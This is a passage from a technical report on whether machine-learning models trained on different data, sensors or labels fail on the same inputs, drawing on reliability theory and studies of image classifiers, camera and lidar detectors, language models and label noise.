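Averaging the difficulties as in the earlier examples gives recipe A a mean pfd of 0.0067, and the following figures for pairs of models.

| Pair | Probability that both fail | Product of the mean pfds | Ratio |
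|---|---|---|---|
| Two models from A | 0.00164 | 0.0000449 | 36 |
| One from A and one from B | 0.00141 | 0.0000446 | 32 |
| One from A and one from C | 0.0000189 | 0.0000423 | 0.45 |

Recipe B's models miss pedestrians three times as often as A's on clear days and a quarter as often in night rain. Despite these differences, using B for the second model reduces joint failures by only 14%, because over 97% of the joint failures of two A models involve occluded pedestrians, and B's models miss them nearly as often. If B never failed on the other two groups, the probability that both models fail would still be 0.0014. Halving B's difficulty on occluded pedestrians would cut the original figure by about half.

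Recipe C has a mean pfd similar to B's, but it is worse than both A and B on clear days and almost always detects occluded pedestrians. The covariance between A and C is negative, so the pair does better than independence predicts. Methodologies with different difficulty functions do not always have negatively correlated failures, contrary to what Rosales and colleagues write. The functions for A and B differ, but their covariance is strongly positive.

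Two A models are 87 times as likely to fail together as an A model and a C model, but disagreement rates barely reflect this difference. Two A models disagree on 1.01% of demands, A and B on 1.05%, and A and C on 1.30%.

The ratios also depend on the environment. If night rain and occluded pedestrians become twice as common, and clear days less common, two A models fail together twice as often, but the ratio falls from 36 to 21. An engineer therefore can't use a ratio measured in one city as a correction factor in another.

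Real groups are also less uniform than these. Suppose one in ten of the occluded pedestrians is invisible to the camera until it is too late to brake. If recipe A's average difficulty for the group is still 0.40, the difficulty is 1 for the invisible pedestrians and about 0.33 for the rest. The probability that two A models both fail then rises from 0.00164 to 0.00204. Dividing demands into better groups is not easy. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted inputs into eight groups by how uncertain two networks were about them, but the networks' failures were still not independent within the groups.

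Every model that uses this camera misses the invisible pedestrians, so no recipe can bring θ for the occluded group below 0.10, and recipe C's figure of 0.001 is impossible. Any two such models then fail together with probability at least 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, which is 53 times the figure for A and C in the table. To go lower, the developer would have to give one channel a different view of the scene, for example with a camera mounted elsewhere.

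## How often do models trained on separately drawn data fail on the same inputs?

The failure rates of recipes A, B and C are hypothetical, but researchers have measured how often real models fail together. In the simplest case, two networks share a sourcing recipe and differ only in which examples they received. In these experiments, the second network fails on about half or more of the inputs that the first fails on.

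### Two networks, two samples

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) drew two non-overlapping training sets of equal size from one labelled dataset. They trained two classifiers with the same architecture, one on each set, until each fitted its training examples perfectly. They then compared how often a classifier was right on new inputs with how often the two classifiers gave the same answer.

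Two classifiers trained on separately drawn data agreed with each other about as often as each was correct. For example, two classifiers that were each right half the time on a ten-class problem would agree on about half the inputs. They could have agreed much less often if they made different mistakes, or much more often if they made the same ones. The result held for networks trained on various numbers of images from CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and for decision trees on 92 small classification tasks.

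Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, tested whether two classifiers disagree about as often as each is wrong. They trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images each, varied one source of difference between the networks at a time, and averaged the results over 100 networks.

| What differed between the networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Share of one network's failures that the other shares |
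|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting values | 33.6% | 34.8% | at least 48% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | at least 48% |
| Starting values only | 33.7% | 30.7% | at least 54% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% | at least 55% |

The last column is a new calculation from the disagreement identity, which gives only a lower bound when there are more than two classes. If failures were independent, the share would be about 34%.

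When the disagreement rate equals the error rate *p*, both networks fail on the same input with probability at least *p* − ½*p* = ½*p*. The second network therefore fails on at least half of the first one's failures, however small *p* is.

The guaranteed overlap in failures was 54% when models differed only in their starting values, and still 48% when they were trained on separate images. These figures are minimums, so the gap between the true overlaps could be larger or smaller than six percentage points.

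### An exact figure from 60,000 training runs

The overlap itself can be calculated from Jordan's repeated runs on CIFAR-10, where the error rate was much lower, with networks misclassifying 5.58% of the test photographs on average. Jordan used each photograph's failure rate to calculate how much a network's test accuracy would vary between runs if its failures on different photographs were independent. The calculated standard deviation was 0.145 percentage points, close to the observed 0.149.

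For *n* test photographs, the square of that standard deviation is E[θ(1 − θ)]/*n*. With 10,000 photographs, E[θ(1 − θ)] is therefore 0.021. Subtracting this from the mean error rate gives the probability that two networks both fail:

E[θ²] = 0.0558 − 0.0210 = 0.0348.

Two networks therefore both fail on about 3.5% of the photographs, eleven times the 0.31% expected if their failures were independent. The second network fails on 62% of the photographs that the first gets wrong. The standard deviation of θ is 0.18, more than three times its mean. These networks shared one training collection, so separate collections might reduce the overlap somewhat.

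Jordan also divided the ten classes into two groups in all 511 possible ways and trained networks on each two-class problem. The error rate divided by 2*n* predicted the variance in test accuracy almost perfectly. This formula implies that two networks fail on the same photograph half as often as one network fails, as class-wise calibration predicts. The usual formula, which treats every photograph as equally difficult, was far less accurate.

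### Agreement can hide a shared failure

Nakkiran and Bansal found that the equality between disagreement and error held only on average. On many individual inputs, networks disagreed much more or much less often than they erred. This doesn't fit a simple explanation they considered, in which every network gets the easy inputs right and guesses at random on the hard ones. Disagreement and error would then be equally frequent on each input.

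Jiang and colleagues proved that class-wise calibration, which Jordan later used, is enough to produce the equality. Errors and disagreements are then equally frequent across a whole group of inputs, even though they don't match on each one.

Looking for disagreement between networks can miss dangerous inputs. If every network gives the same wrong answer on an input, the error rate there is 100% and the disagreement rate is zero. The average disagreement rate may still estimate the average error rate well, but it cannot be used to identify that input.

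The equality also becomes less reliable when test inputs differ from the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained each network on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested it on all four. Networks that started from a pretrained backbone came close to the equality in most combinations, except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

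Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration worsens as networks disagree more, even on inputs like those in the training data. They also point out that using disagreement to estimate the error rate without labels is circular, because checking that the networks are calibrated on new data requires labels.

If two networks disagree less often than they err, the second fails on more than half of the inputs the first gets wrong. This could happen if unfamiliar inputs lead both networks to the same wrong answer. If they disagree more often than they err, the guaranteed overlap falls below half.

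### Language models from different developers

A buyer of two channels would probably get them from two suppliers. Language models are the best-studied example of models trained on separately collected data. Each developer collects its own training text, although much of it comes from the same public sources.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain a measure called *error consistency*, which researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people. It starts with the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and corrects for the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, a total of 82%. If they are actually both right on 85% and both wrong on 5%, the total is 90%, and their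 error consistency is

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Zero means independence, and one means that the models fail on exactly the same questions. When two models have the same error rate *p*, error consistency equals the ordinary correlation *r* between their failures, and

P(second fails | first fails) = *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

In the example, this comes to 50%. For two versions drawn independently from one process, *r* also equals Var[θ] divided by E[θ](1 − E[θ]), the largest variance possible at that error rate. A measured correlation therefore indicates how much difficulty varies across inputs.

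Several recent studies report correlated failures among models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine developers on a mix of easier benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared five models on 500 everyday calculation problems.

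| Study | Test | Correlation between models' failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | Easier benchmarks | 0.46 on average |
| Chen | MMLU-Pro | 0.38 on average |
| Kohli | Sentence pairs | 0.39 on average |
| *The ORCA Benchmark* | Calculations | about 0.38 to 0.65 |

Kohli's models had an average error rate of 32%. At that rate, a correlation of 0.39 means that a second model is wrong on about 59% of the items that the first gets wrong. Choosing a different developer lowered the correlation only slightly in Chen's tests. On the easier benchmarks, it was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

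Correlations between forecasting errors are harder to interpret, because part of any forecasting error comes from the event itself. If two good forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, their errors are identical, although neither made a mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions, and 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, so chance events probably don't explain the whole correlation.

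### Sharing a failure and sharing a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, but used a different measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
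| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |

These percentages don't measure how often both models fail. The score would be zero for two models that fail on exactly the same questions but always choose different wrong answers, and it could be 100% for two models that share only one failure in thousands of questions. Matching wrong answers matter mainly in systems that rely on comparing outputs.

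The correction for chance also removes too little agreement, because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally attractive. Models with nothing else in common may give the same wrong answer if it is especially plausible. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, made a better correction with 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. They then compared how often the pair gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong, with the rate expected from that estimate and the two models' error rates.

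Tieman and Markou measured how alike two models' writing on unrelated topics was by how much space a compression program could save by storing the texts together. The average excess was 0.17 for the most alike pairs and 0.09 for the least alike, on a scale where zero is chance and one is the maximum. Shared traps therefore don't fully explain why models give the same wrong answers. The remaining excess may still come from some questions being harder than others, because the correction uses each model's overall error rate and not its error rate on each question.

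Goel and colleagues developed another measure, CAPA, which uses the probability each model gives every possible answer. It compares the models' observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, which is calculated as if each model always gave the correct answer its average confidence and split the remaining probability equally among the wrong ones. If there are four options and each model's average confidence in the correct answer is 70%, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

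Among 130 models tested on MMLU-Pro and another set of difficult tasks, the more accurate models were more alike, as measured by CAPA. Each model was compared only with similarly accurate models from other developers. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. Both results are evidence against the hope that models will fail more independently as they improve, although neither study measured joint failure directly.

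### Questions that every model gets wrong

How often pairs of models fail together is enough to describe a two-model system, but not a larger one. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and every pair fails together on a quarter of all questions. All three fail together on one question in eight if they are fully independent, on a quarter of questions if the number of failures per question is always odd, and on none if it is always even. Chen proves more generally that for three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail.

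Chen counted the problems that every model got wrong. Of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models, from 21 developers, failed on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. Because there were so few such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

Multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions. When the questions were multiple-choice, there was no question that every model got wrong, but without the answer options, all the models failed on 10 of the 79. In a large group of models, at least one may pick the right option by luck. A detector isn't given the right answer among a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may make shared failures look rarer than they would be in a perception system.

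In Kohli's test, all nine models were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, the expected number of items they all got wrong would be less than one. Kohli had labels from 100 people for each item and used them to check whether the models were wrong on the same items that people disagreed about. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the annotators disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors within each group. The correlation between the models' errors should have survived the shuffling if human disagreement explained it, but it fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

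Kohli concludes that shared difficulty explains little of the dependence. This is true of difficulty for people, but θ is the probability that a *model* fails, and human disagreement may be a poor guide to it. θ could still vary widely in ways that people do not notice. An engineer who asks people to list the hard scenes may therefore miss many that are hard for detectors.

### Wrong answer keys and overlapping data

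Wrong reference labels can make two correct models appear to fail together. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong, and two models each fail on 1% of questions, independently of each other. Each model then appears to have an error rate of about 2%, and they appear to fail together on about 1% of questions. The second model seems to share half of the first one's failures, when it actually shares about 1%.

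This distortion grows as models improve, because faulty labels make up a larger share of the errors that remain. It could contribute to the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors, and could explain some of the 17 mathematics problems that all of Chen's models got wrong. Grading software can also introduce errors. An earlier version of Chen's grading software got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points because it handled long answers badly.

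In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated rough quantities, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error by only 5.3%, so wrong labels were not the main cause of the errors. They may be the main cause on a test where models make very few errors.

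Overlapping training text is harder to rule out, since outside researchers can't compare all these developers' private collections. In the image experiments, Jiang and colleagues' networks shared at least 48% of their failures even when they had no training images in common. Models can therefore fail together often without having seen any of the same examples, although those images all came from one collection.

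Shared architecture and developer explain only part of the similarity between language models. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the Hugging Face data, the average rate of matching wrong answers across all pairs was 42%. A shared base architecture raised the rate by about 8 percentage points, and a shared developer raised it by about 7. Goel and colleagues' preliminary tests suggest that switching to Mamba, a different type of network, may not be enough to make models more diverse.

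Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. They knew of no public statement linking the two models.

### From common errors to rare ones

For trained models, difficulty almost certainly varies widely across ordinary test inputs. Jordan's measurements on photographs give a standard deviation for θ directly. The language-model correlations also suggest wide variation, though it is somewhat uncertain how much of the correlation comes from faulty labels.

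The overlap is less clear for a detector that fails once in a thousand demands or less often, because Jordan's networks failed on about one photograph in 18, and Jiang and colleagues' on one in three. As with written programs, the overlap could rise or fall as models improve, depending on which failures disappear. The trend Goel and colleagues found makes a fall seem less likely, but they did not study models with such low error rates.

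Rare scenes are a separate problem because a test can easily miss them. Suppose every model fails on one kind of scene that occurs once in 100,000 demands. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen images has a 90% chance of containing no such scene, so the measured correlation would probably not reflect it. Yet this scene alone would give any pair of models a joint failure probability of at least 10⁻⁵, ten times the 10⁻⁶ that two independent channels, each with a pfd of 10⁻³, would achieve.

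Many benchmark failures have little to do with safety. Two classifiers that both mistake a blurred cat for a dog count as failing together, but a braking system would not need to tell cats from dogs. Its developer needs to know how often two detectors miss the same pedestrians, and accurate detectors provide few examples. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand would miss only about ten in a test of 10,000, too few to estimate precisely what share a second detector would also miss.

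## Does collecting data by different means change which inputs are hard?

Two networks trained on separate datasets collected by the same method still share about half or more of their failures, because a second dataset fills only the gaps that arose by chance. Reducing the overlap further requires a second method that produces networks that do well on the inputs where the first method's networks tend to fail. In the Littlewood–Miller model, this lowers the covariance between θA and θB. A new collection method can do this only if it changes what makes those inputs hard.

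### Four ways to collect differently

| What differs between the collections | Difficulty it could change | Difficulty it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Places and seasons | Scenes that are rare in one place, and misleading patterns peculiar to it | Scenes that are rare everywhere |
| Rules for selecting images | Scenes that random selection seldom captures | Scenes that neither rule favours |
| Sensors | Information that one sensor does not record | Conditions that degrade both sensors |
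| A search for the other channel's failures | Demands on which the first model fails for lack of examples | Failures that nobody notices |

Suppose one supplier films in Lisbon in summer and another films in Oslo in winter. Snow and heavy coats are rare in the Lisbon footage and common in the Oslo footage, so the model trained on the Oslo footage should handle them better. If many pedestrians in Oslo walk along the road, that model is also less likely to rely on the pavement to recognise them. But wheelchair users at night may be rare in both sets of footage, and then both models will tend to miss them.

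A fleet of cars records far more footage than anyone can label, so some rule has to select what to keep. One rule might keep every thousandth frame, and another might keep the seconds before a driver brakes hard. If the braking rule makes wheelchair users at night 20 times as common as in the earlier example, the chance that 100,000 images contain none falls from 37% to about two in a billion. The rule doesn't help with people whom drivers pass without braking.

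A different sensor can supply information that a camera never records. For example, a pedestrian hidden by fog may still reflect a radar signal.

The most direct approach is to find demands that the first model fails on and collect similar ones for the second. *Boosting*, an older technique, does this within a single dataset by giving each new model more of the examples that earlier models got wrong. The search makes the second development depend on the first, but this dependence can be an advantage, as it was when a manager told one team to avoid the other's algorithm. The main obstacle is labelling time. If the first model fails on one demand in a thousand, finding a thousand failures means labelling about a million images, which takes about 33,000 hours at two minutes each.

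### Engine diagnosis in the 1990s

Researchers first applied the Littlewood–Miller model to neural networks in the 1990s. Training another network costs far less than hiring another team of programmers, so Partridge and Yates (1996), in *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, produced more networks than they needed and compared three ways of choosing a good subset. Sharkey and Sharkey (1997), in *Combining diverse neural nets*, warn that a simple program can do one of their tasks, deciding whether a line is longer than a given length, but it took many carefully selected and combined networks to come close to the program's accuracy.

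A developer who wants networks that fail on different inputs can vary the training data, the architecture or the random initial weights. Sharkey and Sharkey expected the data to matter most. They argued that it determines what a network learns, while the other two mainly affect whether training succeeds and how long it takes.

They tested this on a task from *Diverse neural net solutions to a fault diagnosis problem* (Sharkey, Sharkey and Chandroth, 1996). The networks classified whether a ship's diesel engine was injecting fuel too early, too late or at the right time, using simulated readings of the pressure and temperature inside a cylinder. The researchers made nine non-overlapping training sets of 150 examples each and trained a network on each set from each of nine sets of initial weights. They did this separately for pressure, temperature and both together, which gave 243 networks.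 The average network was right on about 98% of 314 test examples.

| What differed between the networks | Correlation between their failures |
|---|---|
| Initial weights (pressure data) | 0.93 to 0.99, average 0.96 |
| Training examples (pressure data) | 0.17 to 0.90, average 0.54 |
| Sensor (pressure for one, temperature for the other) | Within 0.05 of zero in 68 of 81 comparisons, highest 0.40 |

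The averages and the count of 68 are new calculations from the published correlations. They support the expectation that data matters more than initial weights, and suggest that changing the sensor matters more than changing the sample.

The correlations are based on very few failures, because an accuracy of 98% leaves only five or six errors per network. Suppose a temperature network failed on 10% of the demands that a pressure network failed on, which is more than five times its ordinary failure rate. If the pressure network failed five times in a test, there would still be a 59% chance that the temperature network failed on none of those five demands.

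Even a correlation of 0.05 is too high for some purposes. If two channels each have a pfd of 10⁻³ and their failures have a correlation of 0.05, the second fails on about 5% of the first one's failures. The pair's pfd is then 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, or 51 times the figure for independent channels.

Sharkey and Sharkey also report that a majority vote of three networks trained on different types of data was right on all 314 test examples. They had picked those three because no two of them failed on the same test example, which guaranteed a perfect vote. The vote was also right on all of a further 100 examples, but a single typical network would have about a 19% chance of doing the same.

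The researchers even got perfect scores without a second sensor. They distorted the pressure readings by passing them through other networks, trained new networks on the distorted versions, and again picked three with no shared failures. With enough candidates, it is easy to find three that happen to fail on different examples in a small test. The table is better evidence for the value of a second sensor, because it covers networks that nobody selected for their failures.

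### Photographs from different sources

Two channels that both use cameras cannot benefit from using different sensors, but their developers can obtain images from different sources. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 image classifiers. They paired a standard network trained on ImageNet with models that differed from it in initial weights, training settings, architecture, training objective or dataset. For most comparisons, they used only models that were 74% to 78% accurate.

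The share of photographs that exactly one model classified correctly rose with the size of the change. Among equally accurate models, each extra percentage point of this share means half a point fewer joint failures. The standard network was 76.5% accurate and ALIGN, a model trained on captioned web images, was 75.5%. Combining their outputs raised accuracy to 83.4%. CLIP, a model similar to ALIGN, did better than the standard network on human-made objects and worse on nature photographs. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP was trained on a very different collection of images.

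CLIP and ALIGN also differ from the standard network in their training objective. They learn to match images with captions, whereas the standard network learns to assign class labels. The pairs with the least similar errors tended to differ in both dataset and objective, so we can't tell from the study how much a new dataset would help by itself.

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, came closer to isolating the effect of the data source. They trained CLIP models with the same architecture and objective on images and captions from six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo company Shutterstock. They compared each model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs with its accuracy on unusual images. Shutterstock data gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit data gave the most robust models for objects photographed from odd angles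 or against unexpected backgrounds. Caption styles also differed between sources, so the labels varied along with the images.

Nguyen and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture of two sources was less robust on each test than a model trained on whichever source was better for that test. This was true even when the mixture contained all 30 million examples from both sources and the single source only 15 million. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models gave about the same robustness as mixing their data. A 1-out-of-2 system doesn't average its channels, because one correct detection is enough, so a developer with two sources may do better to train each channel on a different source than to train both on the mixture. The size of the benefit can't be determined from accuracy figures alone.

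### Datasets that look different

Two collections can differ visibly and still produce models that fail on the same inputs. The computer-vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, and later Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He, trained classifiers to guess which dataset a photograph came from, and the classifiers did much better than chance. But a classifier can use any clue that separates the datasets, including image compression or colour balance. If a developer split one collection in half at random and compressed one half more heavily, a classifier could tell the halves apart almost perfectly, even though wheelchair users would be equally scarce in both.

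Conversely, two collections can be almost impossible to tell apart and still produce models with different weaknesses. Suppose they differ only in that one in 10,000 images in the second collection shows a wheelchair user at night, and the first has none. Given a random image from either collection, the best possible classifier would guess its source correctly 50.005% of the time. But if the second collection has a million images, it contains a hundred such images, which may be enough to lower θB for those demands.

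### Cameras and lidar on real roads

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compares a detector that uses cameras with one that uses *lidar*, which measures distances with laser pulses. The main test covered 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. An object counted as found if the detector's box and the labelled box, viewed from above, had an intersection over union of more than 0.3. The last column below is a new calculation from the paper's results.

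| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

The lidar detector missed 58% of the objects that the camera detector missed, compared with 40% of all objects. Adding the camera to the lidar would reduce the number of missed objects by about a fifth, whereas adding an independent detector with the camera's miss rate would nearly halve it. The correlation between the two detectors' failures was 0.40, similar to those for language models from different developers.

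Distance makes objects hard for both detectors, because a faraway object covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses. But it doesn't explain all the shared misses, since within every distance band both detectors missed the same objects more often than expected by chance. Size also matters, and both detectors missed 82% of pedestrians who were far away and reflected few pulses.

The sensors also had different strengths. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones and 2.9% of trucks, while the lidar alone found 14.3% of cones and 24.2% of trucks. The correlation between their failures was 0.51 for objects beyond 50 metres and 0.16 for objects within 10 metres. The second sensor therefore helps most with the nearest objects, which matter most for emergency braking.

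These detectors fail far more often than a safety system could be allowed to. Some of the camera's misses are probably errors in judging distance, since a box in the wrong place counts as a miss. The two detectors presumably learned from the same streets and labels, so training them on different data might further reduce the overlap in their failures. Cao and colleagues did not test radar or analyse the weather, so their results neither support nor refute Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' argument that rain and fog affect a camera but not a radar.

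Back-to-back testing needs no labels, so it could reduce the work of searching for the camera's failures, but it would find only the 42% that the lidar did not share.

### Why different measurements can fail together

Engineers use the term *functional diversity* when channels receive different inputs, as in a reactor protection system where one channel measures pressure and the other measures temperature. *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 1999) shows that these differences don't guarantee that the channels fail independently across demands, even if they fail independently on any particular demand.

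A demand in their model is a pair of readings, *p* for pressure and *t* for temperature, which occurs with probability *f*(*p*, *t*). If θP(*p*) and θT(*t*) are the difficulties for the two channels, then

P(both fail) = Σ *f*(*p*, *t*) θP(*p*) θT(*t*).

This equals the product of the two mean pfds if pressure and temperature are statistically independent. In most physical systems they are not.

Suppose each reading is high on 10% of demands, and each channel fails on 1% of the demands where its own reading is high and on no others. Each channel then has a pfd of 10⁻³. If the readings are unrelated, both are high on 1% of demands, and the pair fails with probability 10⁻⁶. If they are always high together, the probability is 10⁻⁵. If they are never high together, the pair never fails. The pair's pfd therefore depends on how often the plant produces both high readings at once, even though the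 channels have nothing in common. Distance has a similar effect on cameras and lidar because it weakens both signals at once.

Different sensors can also share faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) catalogues faults in cameras, lidar and radar. One of these faults, firmware that wrongly discards valid detections, can happen in any of the three.

Littlewood and colleagues call functional diversity sensible and probably a good way to achieve high reliability. They object only to the claim that it makes failures independent. In a later paper, *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (2000), they add that research has found no simple way to set an upper limit on the correlation between failures.

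An experiment with simulated sensors fits this view. Gottschalk and colleagues gave networks flat images of three-dimensional digits seen from up to five directions. This reduced the correlation between failures more than the other methods they tried, but not enough to reduce the test data needed by as much as independent channels would.

### What diversity costs

A second channel with different strengths may be less accurate overall, but Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that it can still help. Combining a network that was 76.2% accurate with a CLIP model that was only 63.3% accurate gave 77.7%. That was a gain of 1.5 percentage points, compared with nearly 7 for ALIGN, which was as accurate as the first network. In another test, adding several models with accuracies of at most 77.4% to one with 82.9% gave 86.7%.

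Rosales and colleagues trained 14 image classifiers and tested all 364 possible groups of three, with less encouraging results. With majority voting, most groups were less accurate than their best member. Averaging the models' scores worked better, probably because a confident model can then outweigh two unsure ones. Groups whose members disagreed more tended to gain less. The members' average accuracy predicted performance on altered photographs better than either diversity measure tested.

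The models in that study differed in architecture and training method, so the study did not test the effect of different data. Its result for voting also does not apply to a 1-out-of-2 system, where a weak channel cannot make the system miss a pedestrian that the other channel detects, although a second good model might prevent more misses than a weak one.

Training models on different data can make their failures less correlated, but it can also make each model less accurate. When Gottschalk and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of images, the correlation between their failures fell from 0.71 to 0.58 on handwritten letters and from 0.73 to 0.66 on CIFAR-10 photographs. Changing the architecture or how the initial weights were set made almost no difference to the correlation. Using separate images also lowered the networks' average accuracy, from 91.2% to 89.7% on letters and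 from 72.3% to 66.1% on photographs.

We can estimate from these figures how often both networks failed if we assume that the two networks in each pair were equally accurate. On letters, both failed on about 6.5% of inputs whether or not they shared training images. On photographs, both failed on about 22% of inputs when they shared training images and about 26% when they did not. The lower correlation did not reduce joint failures because the individual networks failed more often. A developer should therefore compare pairs by how often both channels fail, not by correlation alone.

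Explicitly penalising similarity carries the same risk. Gottschalk and colleagues could reduce the average correlation to zero by penalising shared failures, but the individual networks got worse. Rosales and colleagues tried to make three networks rely on different parts of each image. In their first attempt, the group reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for three separately trained networks with different architectures.

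Dividing a fixed collection of data between two channels can leave both short of examples. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest avoiding this problem by choosing data that differs in kind, without giving any network less of it. A second source or sensor adds information, but it also costs more.

### Which differences have evidence behind them?

The strongest evidence is for using different sensors. Failures were almost uncorrelated in the simulated engine and only weakly correlated for nearby objects on real roads. Lidar and cameras still missed the same objects more often than would be expected by chance, so the evidence supports adding a second sensor but not multiplying the two pfds.

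When two channels use the same type of sensor, there is moderate evidence that training their models on data from different sources helps. Models trained this way have different strengths, and some pairs make noticeably different errors, but the studies changed captions or training objectives along with the images. Separate samples from one source help less, and may not help at all if each model becomes less accurate.

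There are good reasons to expect some benefit from collecting data in different places and seasons, using different selection rules, and searching for the other channel's failures, but none of the studies above measured whether these methods reduce joint failures. A direct test would compare two pairs of detectors, each trained on a separate collection. One pair's collections would come from the same city and the other's from two different cities, with the same architecture, labelling instructions and number of images. The test would count the pedestrians missed by both detectors in each pair.

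## Does labelling data by different means change which inputs are hard?

Two detectors can be trained on images from different streets, seasons and cameras and still miss the same people if annotators label both collections in the same way. Labelling, like writing a program or collecting images, has uncertain results, so it has its own difficulty function. This function, the *label difficulty* λ(*x*), is the probability that a label for *x* is wrong. It depends on the labelling guideline, the people who apply it, and how much of the scene they can see.

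### How wrong labels become wrong models

A simple model connects label difficulty to learner failure. Suppose there are two classes, and a learner gives *x* the most common label among *n* similar training examples, where *n* is odd. Each label is independently wrong with probability λ. The learner fails on *x* if more than half of these labels are wrong, so Eckhardt and Lee's formula for majority voting gives the difficulty θ of *x*, with labels in place of versions.

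| Similar examples | θ if 30% of labels are wrong | θ if 60% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.00001 | 0.98 |

When 30% of labels are wrong, more data almost eliminates the failures. When 60% are wrong, more data makes failure almost certain.

Now suppose that annotators mislabel 30% of examples for nine-tenths of demands and 60% for the rest, and that two models learn from separate datasets, both labelled this way.

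| | 11 similar examples | 101 similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| One model fails | 14.6% | 9.8% |
| Both models fail | 6.2% | 9.6% |
| Second model fails, given that the first has | 43% | 98% |

The extra data improves each model but makes the pair worse. It removes scattered errors, which the other model would often have avoided, and leaves failures that the two models nearly always share.

Real networks also tolerate scattered errors, though less well than this learner. *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels* trained networks on pathology images and found that they could compensate when up to 10% of examples were mislabelled in a two-class task, and up to 20% in tasks with more classes. But the errors people make are often concentrated in particular classes. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, reports that labelling errors in cancer datasets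 more commonly affect some conditions than spread evenly over all of them.

Asking more people to label the same input removes only some of the errors. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to label the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, three per photograph. A single label was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority label 9% of the time. If the workers had erred independently, the majority would have been wrong on at most 8.3% of photographs. The published figures also imply that all three workers chose the same wrong class for about 240 photographs. Independent errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes would have produced about three such cases.

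The workers also labelled CIFAR-100, giving each photograph one label. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, they chose one particular wrong class more often than the right one. A learner that followed the most common label would get typical members of these classes wrong, and would probably make the same mistake if trained on a second set of labels from similar workers. A real network might still learn to recognise the clearest streetcars, because the workers may have labelled most of those correctly.

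### What a second labelling process could change

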